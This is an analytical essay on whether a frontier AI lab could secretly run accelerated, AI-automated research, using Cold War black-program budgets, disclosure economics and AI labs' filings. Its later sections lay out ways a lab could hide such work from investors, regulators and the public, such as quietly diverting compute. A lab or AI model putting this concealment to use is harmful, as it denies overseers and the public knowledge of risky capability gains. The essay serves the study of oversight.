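Stealth technology became public knowledge years before the F-117 did. The headline of The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stealth' plane* dated the first disclosure to 1976, but heavy publicity came in the summer of 1980. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980) reported that Perry had widened access to the information that spring, from a very small number of people on Capitol Hill to more than 100 members and officials of Congress. On August 11 a trade magazine referred to a stealth bomber, and on August 22 another reported that the United States was test-flying several nearly invisible aircraft.

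Defense Secretary Harold Brown held a press conference the same day and told reporters that the leaks had made denial impossible. According to the transcript, Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), he announced that the United States could now build aircraft that existing air defenses could not successfully intercept. Perry said that flight tests had gone very well and that annual funding was 100 times what it had been in 1977. Neither official revealed that Lockheed was building the F-117, or what it looked like.

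The presidential election was less than three months away, and Republicans accused the administration of using a military secret to win votes. The editor of one of the magazines said a senior defense official had briefed him at least two days before the full armed services committees learned of the project (*Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move*). A House subcommittee held four days of hearings, and its report, *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (House Armed Services Committee, 1981), came out the following February. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure*, the report found that Brown had been trying to make the administration look good and had seriously damaged national security.

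*Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details* (Burt, 1980) reports Brown's defense that confirming the program helped protect its vital details. This defense held up better than the subcommittee expected. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the F-117 for another eight years, and outsiders guessed its shape so badly that a popular model kit looked almost nothing like it. But protecting the details did not require Brown and Perry to boast about the technology's performance or the growth of its budget.

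Collier writes that only eight members of Congress were aware of stealth programs. That cannot be right for stealth technology in general after the spring of 1980, but eight may be the number of members the Pentagon trusted with the details of particular aircraft. A member could know that stealth existed without knowing that the Air Force had ordered a squadron, or what it would cost.

In July 1986 an F-117 crashed in a California forest. The Air Force closed the airspace and posted armed guards, who turned away even firefighters. A month later The Press' *Pentagon holds back ‘stealth’ progress cash* (1986) named Lockheed as the builder of a stealth fighter. It reported that the Pentagon was withholding payments and that a congressional panel was looking into a security breakdown at the company. Investors usually complain that they hear too little, but a funder with its own reasons for secrecy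 can punish a contractor for revealing too much.

The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 on November 10, 1988, and released one grainy photograph. The public did not see the aircraft up close until April 21, 1990, after it had flown in combat over Panama. The Air Force revealed the final cost around the same time, when almost the whole fleet had been delivered, so the public could not object to the price before the government paid it.

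### Trouble hidden from the funder

When the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117, officers presented it as a model program that had succeeded largely because of light oversight. A few years later, the Air Force told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had risen by 53% and that the schedule had slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed. If development ended up costing nearly $2 billion, the original estimate was probably around $1.3 billion. Many unclassified weapons programs have done worse, but Congress and the newspapers tend to learn of their problems while there is still time to fix them.

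The Navy's A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft for carriers, was also a special access program, but it went much worse. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney reviewed the Pentagon's main aircraft projects and told Congress that the A-12 was broadly on course. Within weeks the contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, told the Navy that they could meet neither the schedule nor the price ceiling. A Navy inquiry found that managers had seen signs of trouble but had given their superiors an overly optimistic picture. Cheney cancelled the program in January 1991, before a single A-12 had flown. The managers' reports had misled even him, and because the program was secret, few outsiders could check them. The secrecy did not, however, make the aircraft overweight or late.

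The National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and operates American spy satellites, had too much money. The government did not admit that the office existed until 1992. In 1995 it was revealed to have more than $1 billion in unspent funds, and later counts raised the figure to several billion. Its managers had asked for money well before they needed it, and the balances grew as satellite projects ran late and Congress kept approving new funds. The director of central intelligence, John Deutch, removed the office's two most senior officials in 1996. Both Congress and Deutch had the legal authority to see the accounts, but they evidently did not notice how much money had built up.

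### The argument over cost figures

Defenders of black programs argued, with good reason, that the longer the Soviet Union did not know about stealth, the later it would start work on radars that could detect stealth aircraft. Even a photograph could help the Soviets, since a stealth aircraft's outline gives clues about how to detect it.

They also argued that secrecy made programs faster. Alan Brown, the first manager of the F-117 program, dealt with an Air Force team of only six officers and was glad to leave contracts and paperwork to a colleague. This seems to me to support small teams more than secrecy. The Air Force could have assigned six officers to an unclassified aircraft, and Lockheed could then have hired people without making them wait for security clearances.

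Members of Congress who wanted cost figures mostly accepted the argument about countermeasures. They quarreled with Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger over Northrop's B-2 stealth bomber, which was far more expensive than the F-117. Senator John Glenn, a former military pilot, warned Weinberger that hiding the bomber's cost was eroding support for it. In 1986 Les Aspin and Bill Dickinson, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, asked for "the most basic numbers" on the bomber and a secret cruise missile. They agreed that some programs had to be secret but wanted as much as possible in the open.

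A total price probably would not have helped a Soviet radar engineer, but a year-by-year breakdown might have suggested how many bombers were coming and when, so Weinberger had some reason for his reluctance. He released some figures anyway, expecting that he would have to sooner or later. Congress ordered further disclosures in the 1987 act that also created the reporting law. Ben Rich, who had spent his career keeping secrets, wrote in his memoirs that secrecy should not be used to cover up mistakes or block outside oversight.

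The bomber's rising cost explains some of the reluctance. In 1981 the Air Force projected that 132 bombers would cost $36.6 billion, and it later raised the estimate to $43 billion. It then told a few senators and representatives to expect at least 20% more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Bomber*. By 1989 the public figure was $70 billion, partly because of inflation. Even Northrop's shareholders did not know what the company earned on the bomber, though it brought in about half of the company's sales (the Los Angeles Times' *Debut of Secret Plane*).

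The Pentagon and Northrop became much more open once they had to defend the bomber in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Led to Sticker Shock* described television advertisements and press kits with photographs that would once have been highly classified, while many small suppliers still did not know what aircraft their parts were for. Critics attributed the change to the need to sell the project to a skeptical Congress. If they were right, the need for money led the Pentagon and Northrop to release information they thought would help them win support.

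When the Air Force presented the yearly bill for the B-2, which was due to reach $8 billion by 1992, Aspin said there was "no chance" of Congress paying it (the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Has 'Sticker Shock' Over B-2*). The end of the Cold War soon weakened the case for the bomber further. The Air Force eventually got about 20 of the 132 it had wanted, at more than $2 billion each.

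## How large a hidden budget can be

A program's yearly cost is usually a better guide than its total cost to how hard it is to hide, because Congress votes money a year at a time. When Congress balked at the B-2, the program's yearly cost was heading for $8 billion, or nearly $20 billion in 2026 dollars. By that measure, the Manhattan Project was large and the F-117 was small. A leading AI lab now spends more in a year than either program did.

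### The Manhattan Project

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the cost is about $33 billion in 2026 dollars.

Other conversions are higher. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* counts only the $1.89 billion spent through the end of 1945, which it converts to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Prices have slightly more than doubled since 1996, so that is about $45 billion today. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, used an index of labor costs because most of the work was construction, and his result is about $43 billion in today's dollars. I'll use $40 billion for the whole project, about 18 times what it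 cost at the time.

The Manhattan Project cost about $0.9 billion in its peak year, or $16 billion in 2026 dollars. This estimate is based on the Congressional Research Service, which gives the peak year's cost only as 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP). The Service dates the peak to 1946, which can't be right because the two shares give different amounts. Federal spending that year was about $55 billion, and 1% of it is $0.55 billion, whereas 0.4% of GDP is nearly $0.9 billion. The shares do fit 1944, the year Brookings names. Federal spending was then about $91 billion and GDP about $209 billion, so the shares come to $0.91 billion and $0.84 billion.

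Adjusting for inflation understates the burden because the economy has grown so much. The same 0.4% of GDP would be almost $130 billion in 2026, and 1% of federal spending would be more than $70 billion.

The war made spending on the atomic bomb much easier to hide. Defense made up almost nine-tenths of federal spending in 1944, and by Brookings' figures the United States spent about three times as much on tanks as on the bomb. The project also looked small at first. General Groves recalled in his memoir, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025), that in September 1942 nobody expected it to cost as much as $100 million. The Army's construction office, where he was deputy chief, spent more than that in a normal week.

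### The F-117

The F-117 program cost $6.56 billion. All-Aero's *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk* (2025) gives $6.265 billion. The $295 million difference equals the Air Force's spending on military construction, so the lower figure presumably leaves out the base. Most of the money was spent in the 1980s. Prices have a little more than tripled since the mid-1980s, so the total is about $21 billion in 2026 dollars.

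Those totals allow only an estimate of spending in the most expensive year. Procurement cost $4.27 billion for 59 aircraft, or about $72 million each, and Lockheed finished at most eight a year, according to All-Aero. Eight aircraft would have cost about $580 million. Development and construction overlapped with early production, so peak annual spending could have been higher, though probably not above $1 billion.

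In 1984, federal spending was about $850 billion and GDP was about $4 trillion. The F-117 program, then at its peak, used between 0.07% and 0.12% of federal spending and about 0.02% of GDP. That is $2 billion to $3 billion in 2026 dollars. The atomic bomb project's peak share of federal spending was roughly 8 to 15 times as large.

### Secret spending today

The US government publishes its total intelligence spending each year but very little about how it spends the money. For fiscal year 2024 it reported $76.5 billion for national intelligence, which includes the CIA and the spy satellites, and $29.8 billion for military intelligence. The sum, $106.3 billion, was a little under 0.4% of GDP, about the same share as the Manhattan Project in its peak year, but it was spread across 18 agencies and many programs.

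Classified weapons research is a separate category that partly overlaps with intelligence. CSBA, a Washington think tank that studies defense budgets, found that $22.4 billion (about $29 billion in 2026 dollars) of the Pentagon's $83.3 billion research request for fiscal 2018 was for classified programs. Outsiders can calculate such totals because unclassified budget tables, such as the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget*, include lines labeled only as classified programs.

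Classified procurement is harder to estimate. If it is about as large as classified research, which is only a rough guess, the two together come to around $60 billion a year. Adding this to the intelligence total would be wrong, because much of the intelligence money is already in the defense budget.

The US government publishes the approximate size of a very large budget but keeps its contents secret. It could fairly easily hide a new program costing $2 billion a year in that budget, but a $70 billion program would make the published totals jump unless other secret programs lost most of their money.

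### What a frontier lab spends

Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Its November 2026 share offering raised another $81.3 billion, a record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

The company's promises to pay for computing are much larger, and the reported total kept changing. Mowshowitz cited a total of roughly $800 billion from the first version of the prospectus, in October. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported a lower figure from the same filing, presumably because it counted fewer commitments. The first amended version gave $895.4 billion. The second, on November 10, gave $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch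 to 2045* (2026).

Even that total depends on what one counts. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) points out that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was in deals that were conditional or that someone could still terminate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside the total. Anthropic's commitments therefore ranged from about $680 billion to more than $1 trillion.

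The figure to compare with a yearly budget is the $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, because these totals include payments that run to 2045. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, so payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year until then. The remaining $449 billion averages only $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045, though the company will surely sign more contracts by then.

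Anthropic's recent costs make the $70.7 billion believable. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Luis Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which implies operating costs of about $17.5 billion. About $2 billion of those costs was a non-cash charge for matching donations.

| One year of spending | In 2026 dollars | Share of US GDP at the time |
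|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year (1944) | $16 billion | 0.4% |
| F-117, peak year (estimate) | $2–3 billion | about 0.02% |
| Classified military research, fiscal 2018 request | $29 billion | 0.1% |
| All US intelligence, fiscal 2024 | $112 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's commitments due in the year from October 2026 | $71 billion | 0.2% |

In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, but plans like these change quickly. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centers. That is about 2% of US GDP, although some of the buildings are abroad and many serve ordinary cloud customers. The labs rent much of their computing from these companies, so adding the labs' spending to theirs would count some of it twice.

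### Could anyone hide $70 billion a year?

A government would struggle to hide a $70 billion program. It would take about 7% of today's US defense budget of roughly $1 trillion, whereas the atomic bomb took a little over 1% of US defense spending in 1944. It would also equal about two-thirds of total US intelligence spending. A major war could make such a program easier to hide by increasing other defense spending, as it did in the 1940s.

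A private company would also have trouble hiding a large budget, partly because its suppliers have investors of their own. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced Anthropic's computing costs through other companies' documents. SpaceX's prospectus shows that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month under a contract for capacity in two groups of data centers. At $15 billion a year, this contract costs nearly as much as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year. Filings from four companies together show $35 billion of debt that financed Google chips Anthropic leases. The filings don't show every reported deal, though. Cape Fear found a reported $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the securities regulator.

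Anyone who reads enough filings can estimate how much computing Anthropic buys, but a lab that wanted to conceal acceleration would only have to hide what its computers are doing.

The managers of the atomic bomb project had a harder time hiding their spending than an AI lab would. Wellerstein calculates that about 80% of the project's money went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium for bombs, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them. Data centers are an ordinary business for an AI lab, but nobody could have passed off the plants as one.

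If Anthropic gave a tenth of its $70.7 billion of computing to AI systems doing AI research, that would be about $7 billion a year, more than twice the highest estimate of spending on the F-117 in its peak year, in 2026 dollars. Anthropic would not need a new contract or loan to do this, and it would not have to add a line to its accounts.

A much larger shift would be harder to hide. Companies report research costs separately from the cost of serving customers, so moving half the chips to research should show up in the accounts, and sales would probably suffer. Investors would then want an explanation. The company could truthfully say it was doing more research, which might satisfy them, but they still wouldn't know whether people or AI systems were doing the work.

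A lab could hide a project more easily on spare computing capacity, since some of Anthropic's contracts may require payment even for computing it doesn't use. But Anthropic may not have much to spare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. If its forecasts are reasonably accurate, it should usually be short of chips. This is consistent with the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing at well above its usual prices. When a lab is short of chips, it loses sales for every chip it diverts to a hidden project.

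Successful automation could also make a lab want far more computing than its sales could justify. It would then have to explain to investors why it needed more money, though it might not have to do so for a while. With the cash it had in October and the proceeds of the share offering, Anthropic could cover its computing commitments for about two years without any revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs.

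## What investors must be shown, and the labs that show little

A lab with enough cash can keep its investors waiting, but first it has to persuade someone to provide the cash. Economists have modeled how much a company must reveal to do that. In the simplest model, any company with good news tells investors. This prediction fails when telling investors also helps rivals, or when investors cannot check the news. A lab whose research is speeding up faces both problems.

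### Selling an idea without giving it away

In a 1962 essay on invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Someone who finds a better way to train AI models risks getting nothing if they describe it to a lab, but won't get an offer if they keep it secret.

Patents solve this problem for many inventions, because the inventor can publish the idea and still charge for its use. They work badly for training methods. A rival could copy a method inside its own data center without anyone noticing, so labs mostly rely on secrecy.

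A lab can raise money for an idea more easily than it can sell the idea outright, because a fund can't do much with a training method unless it also has researchers and chips. The lab's main worry is that the fund will pass the idea on or already owns part of a competitor.

### Why silence looks like bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers often reveal what they know even when no law requires it. Suppose a company knows its own value, but investors consider every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. The company can either prove its value for free or say nothing.

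If every company kept quiet, investors would pay the average value, 50, for each. Any company worth more than 50 would then gain by proving it. Once those companies have done so, the silent ones are worth between 0 and 50, so investors pay only 25 for them, and companies worth more than 25 now have a reason to speak. This continues until only a worthless company has no reason to disclose its value. Investors therefore assume that a silent company is worth nothing.

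By this reasoning, a lab that had doubled the pace of its research would tell its investors, and investors would assume that a silent lab had no impressive progress to report.

The argument holds only if investors know that the company has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they aren't sure, a company with bad news can stay silent. In the example above, if investors think there is an even chance that the company hasn't yet learned its own value, they would pay about 41 for a silent company, because many silent companies have nothing to report. A company that knows it is worth 30 can then stay silent and get the same price. AI labs are in a similar position, since a lab can misjudge how much AI speeds up its own work. A lab that tells an investor "we don't know" may be telling the truth. But this uncertainty only helps companies with disappointing news, and a lab with impressive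 results would still want to show them.

### When telling investors also tells rivals

Robert Verrecchia gave companies with good news a reason to keep quiet. In his 1983 model, disclosure has a proprietary cost, *c*, so a company worth *x* is worth only *x* − *c* after it speaks. A silent company gets the average value of all the silent companies. If every company below some threshold *x\** keeps quiet, that average is *x\**/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

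*x\** − *c* = *x\**/2, so *x\** = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs 10, the threshold is 20, and only the weakest fifth of companies stay silent. If it costs 30, the threshold is 60. A company worth 55 would then get 25 by disclosing and 30 by staying silent, so it stays silent even though it is better than average. Once the cost reaches 50, even the best company gains nothing by disclosing, so no company discloses and investors pay 50 for every company.

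Silence lowers a company's price less when disclosure costs more, because investors know that good companies also have a reason to stay silent. In the example, investors pay 10 for a silent company when disclosure costs 10, and 30 when it costs 30. A lab therefore benefits from being able to say "We can't tell you without telling our competitors", whether or not it has anything worth hiding.

Verrecchia's disclosure cost is the same for every company, so the best companies are always the most willing to disclose. Disclosing acceleration may cost the leading lab more, because it has the most for rivals to copy and may also have the most to fear from regulators. In an invented example, if companies worth more than 80 lose 60 by disclosing and all others lose 10, those worth between about 54 and 80 disclose and the rest stay silent. Investors pay about 44 for a silent company, and even a company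 worth 100 prefers that to the 40 it would have left after disclosing. An outsider could not tell whether a silent lab was far behind or far ahead. Any disclosure cost that jumps sharply enough near the top has this effect.

### Revealing part of the secret

*Innovation and Communication* (1983), by Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter, models a firm that needs outside money while racing rivals to an invention. The firm can convince investors only by publishing some of what it knows, which helps its rivals. A firm that knows a lot can publish more and still expect to win, while a firm that knows little has less to publish. Investors can therefore judge how much a firm knows from how much it reveals, and the firm can keep the rest secret.

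How much a firm will reveal depends partly on how much money it needs. Suppose a lab will be worth $100 billion after raising $10 billion, but investors who have seen nothing would value it at $40 billion. If it keeps quiet, it must give them a quarter of its shares, leaving its existing owners with $75 billion of real value. If it publishes a result that convinces investors but helps rivals enough to cut its value to $90 billion, the new investors get a ninth, and the owners keep $80 billion. Publishing leaves the owners better off as long as the help to rivals lowers the lab's value by less than $15 billion. If the lab needed only $2 billion, that limit would be $3 billion. A lab with larger bills should therefore be more willing to reveal things.

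OpenAI may have helped its rivals while raising money in 2024. In September it published charts showing that its o1 model answered better when it spent longer reasoning, but it hid the reasoning itself, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Three weeks later it announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, the following January. The timing does not prove that OpenAI published the charts to impress investors, who could have seen the model privately, or that DeepSeek needed the charts to build R1. But a rival that had seen them would have known that longer reasoning was worth pursuing.

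### What redaction costs at a public offering

Companies that go public must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which lets them black out details such as prices, specifications and deadlines. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) summarizes a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40% redacted at least one contract. Those companies tended to be younger, spend more on research and face more competition, which would also describe an AI lab.

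After the researchers allowed for other influences, the redacting companies' shares rose about seven percentage points more on the first day of trading than those of other companies. The average rise was about 21%. A first-day rise benefits new shareholders, but it means the company could have charged more for its shares. Redaction thus cost a company selling $100 million of shares about $7 million. Redacting companies also took 13 days longer to go public, and their share prices were more erratic for three years.

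Many of the companies that redacted information seem to have been hiding something valuable. Over the next three years they were more profitable than others in their industry, and their sales grew faster. Their insiders sold shares more slowly, and the companies raised relatively more money in later offerings, when investors could see the results. But the companies chose whether to redact, so some other difference between those that did and those that didn't may explain part of these results.

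Secrecy seems to cost a big lab little if it sells only a small part of itself. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026, and they rose 17%, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). That was a little less than the average rise in Boone's sample. On an offering of $81.3 billion, another seven percentage points would have cost about $5.7 billion, less than half a percent of the company's value of roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Secrecy lowers the price of only the shares a company sells, whereas a disclosure that helps rivals can reduce the value of the whole company.

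Redaction has become easier since the study. Before 2019, a company had to mail the SEC a formal request justifying each deletion, a process that Wake Forest Law Review calls relatively arduous. Companies can now redact many contracts without asking first.

The study is probably weaker evidence about hiding acceleration than about hiding prices. Investors who see a blacked-out price know a price was withheld and can pay less for the shares as a result, but they can't react that way to a measurement the company never had to file.

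### Private briefings

A lab can avoid much of the cost in Verrecchia's model by briefing a few investors under a confidentiality agreement. Venture capital funds often refuse to sign one just to hear a pitch, because they talk to many similar companies. An investor about to put in billions has more reason to sign.

Financial figures from private briefings do become public. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says The Wall Street Journal first reported the $4.8 billion in first-quarter revenue that Anthropic had disclosed to investors, along with the company's second-quarter forecast. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which showed a net loss of $60.4 billion, became public through the journalist Ed Zitron rather than an SEC filing. A journalist would find a leaked account of research progress harder to check than audited accounts.

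Investors may not ask much about research progress. In June 2026 the data company PitchBook published *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note listing what investors still needed to know to justify Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. The list covered profit margins, where the revenue came from, whether existing customers were really spending more, and who would control the company, but not how fast its research was moving. The note did mention that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. That could be a sign that research was speeding up, but Rolfes used it as evidence that customers would find the product useful.

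Anthropic made a similar case in May, when it announced that it had raised $65 billion at that valuation. It stressed business adoption and annualized revenue of more than $47 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Its new investors may well have learned more in private.

The same PitchBook note shows that outsiders could see little of how Anthropic divided its computing costs between research and serving customers. Rolfes subtracted all computing costs from revenue and estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at about 29% in the first quarter and 44% in the second. Four months later, the prospectus showed that serving customers had cost only $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.28 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That implies a margin of about 85%. Computing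 and infrastructure for research had cost another $9.7 billion, four times as much.

This gain in openness came from selling shares to the public. But the disclosed figures also weaken the idea that accounts would expose a lab that moved its chips into automated research. Anthropic already spends far more on computing for research than for customers, so AI systems could take over much of the research without changing either figure much.

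### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised billions while showing the public almost nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 with the single aim of building a safe superintelligence. Calcalist's *Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32B* describes a company with no product, no logo and a one-page website. In early 2025, Fortune (2025) could learn little about it beyond its stated aim.

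SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and a few months later it raised more at $32 billion. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that even the investors had seen only a limited amount of its research. The more than sixfold rise in valuation suggests that investors do not always treat silence as bad news.

Investors seem to have accepted Sutskever's reputation in place of disclosure. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* said that his track record was part of the company's appeal. He worked on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started much of the modern boom, and later on OpenAI's GPT models. Congress trusted Stimson and Marshall in much the same way in 1944. A reputation can bring in money without revealing anything to rivals, but few people have one like Sutskever's.

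Some of SSI's fundraising also went unannounced. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), lists rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion and says SSI officially announced only the first. It cites PitchBook's estimate that the company had raised $7 billion by July 2026. The other $4 billion or so therefore seems to have come in with little publicity.

The chipmaker Nvidia also invested that month, after getting "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research", according to the joint announcement from NVIDIA (2026). The announcement gave no amount, but *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* cites press reports of about $5 billion. Nvidia may have needed less convincing than an ordinary fund, because SSI is likely to spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips. Still, the investment is some evidence that the research impressed people who know the field. Private access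 of this kind also lets a lab inform one investor without informing the market.

In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some SSI investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said publicly that SSI would launch its first model within days. SSI doesn't seem to have released one since. Rumors spread in the meantime, including a researcher's post about a model from an unnamed company that supposedly knew everything he had written in 15 years.

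SSI has kept its methods and progress secret for two years, but it operates on a much smaller scale than the largest labs. Even $12 billion would cover only about two months of the computing payments Anthropic owes in the year from October 2026. A small team might make a breakthrough with that much money, but it could not secretly run research on Anthropic's scale.

SSI was not the only lab to raise money this way. In early 2025 The Information asked why investors kept backing labs without products, and cited Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab as another example. Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had announced the lab in a blog post with little detail about its approach. Thinking Machines released a product for customizing AI models that October, so it was silent for much less time than SSI.

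### Labs with money of their own

DeepSeek did not have to persuade investors. Liang Wenfeng started it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded, and it had no venture capital when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It could have kept its work private, but it published R1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Liang had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that sharing research earned respect and helped attract talented people.

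So a lab can be open without needing investors. But the market can badly misjudge such a lab, as it did DeepSeek. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, largely because investors had only just grasped how well DeepSeek's models worked and how cheaply it seemed to have trained them. Many focused on a training cost of under $6 million, though DeepSeek had explained in its own paper that this figure covered only the final training of an earlier model and left out the research before it.

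Google DeepMind gets its money from Alphabet, which made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. It has to persuade Alphabet's executives to fund it, and they can see its research without any filing. Alphabet's shareholders see much less, because the company reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with other central costs. Alphabet has also borrowed heavily for data centers since 2025, but its lenders can rely on the advertising business to repay them, so they don't need to know how quickly DeepMind is improving its models.

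DeepMind has become more guarded about what it publishes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategically important. Competition probably explains this better than funding does, since DeepMind had the same parent when it published freely. But Alphabet's profits let DeepMind make the change without worrying that it would put off new investors.

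Alphabet also invests in DeepMind's competitors. It owns part of Anthropic, and Globes lists it among SSI's backers. A lab that briefs Alphabet as an investor therefore has to trust it not to share the information with Alphabet's researchers.

### How long Anthropic could go without new money

One startup founder argues that having to raise $20 billion a year would keep labs from hiding their best systems. Anthropic raised far more than that in 2026, which may weaken the argument, because the more a lab raises at once, the longer it can wait before it has to convince investors again. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had larger cash reserves than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

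*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts those reserves at $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while Mowshowitz gives $131 billion. Adding the $81.3 billion from the share offering to the lower figure gives about $203 billion. This is probably a little too high, because Anthropic planned for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

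Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent $482 million on buildings and equipment. That left about $3.45 billion, so it wasn't using up its reserves. But its bills are about to grow much faster. It owes $70.7 billion for computing in the year from October 2026, then an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

The table below adds $15 billion a year for salaries and other non-computing costs. That is generous, since these costs came to only about $2.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year.

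| If revenue from October 2026 | The cash lasts |
|---|---|
| stops completely | just under 2 years |
| falls to half the third-quarter rate | about 2½ years |
| stays at the third-quarter rate | almost 4 years |
| stays at that rate, and Anthropic cancels 30% of its computing | beyond 2030 |

The last row uses Tully's finding that about 70% of the computing contracts, by value, are non-cancellable. It assumes Anthropic could cut each year's payments by the remaining 30%, which is optimistic. The table also leaves out new contracts, taxes and interest. If revenue keeps growing as fast as it has, Anthropic may never need new money for its current commitments.

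Anthropic could therefore probably go about four years without raising money, even if its sales stopped growing, unless it bought much more computing power. The scenario in *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* requires only a few months.

Some pressure remains despite the reserve. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish results every quarter, and investors can sell their shares if they dislike what they see. They have less power to make management disclose more, because a special class of share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

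### When companies claim too much

Needing money can also lead a company to announce progress it has not made. Theranos, a blood-testing company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, raised more than $700 million from investors, who valued it at about $9 billion. Holmes said its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, and the company said its secrecy protected its trade secrets. But its own machine could do only a small number of tests, and Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' equipment.

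Theranos gave its investors private demonstrations. According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, staff often drew a visitor's blood beside the company's own machine and then tested it on another manufacturer's. Theranos also told investors that it expected more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but its actual revenue that year was little more than $100,000. In 2022, a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

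The disclosure models assume that a company may stay silent but cannot lie. Theranos lied, and it could use trade secrets as an excuse to refuse the checks that would have exposed its lies. A lab could also mislead an investor who gets a private look at its research, though the risk is smaller if the investor knows the field as well as Nvidia does.

In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. They alleged that the rate of automation was effectively zero. An outsider would find it even harder to tell who does the work inside a research lab, where people and AI systems routinely share tasks.

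Most flattering claims are neither false nor illegal. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $47 billion in May 2026 was its revenue from a recent, fast-growing period scaled up to a full year. Its actual revenue for the first six months was about a third of that. An investor could correct for this by reading the accounts, but there are no equivalent accounts for research speed.

Exaggeration makes true claims less useful. Suppose one lab in five has doubled the pace of its research and all of those labs announce it, while half of the other labs falsely announce the same. Only one announcement in three is then true, so a lab's announcement should raise an investor's estimate of the chance that the lab has doubled its pace from 20% to only 33%. A lab could therefore describe its acceleration honestly and still leave most of its audience doubtful, which might suit it if it wanted to reassure regulators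 or avoid provoking rivals.

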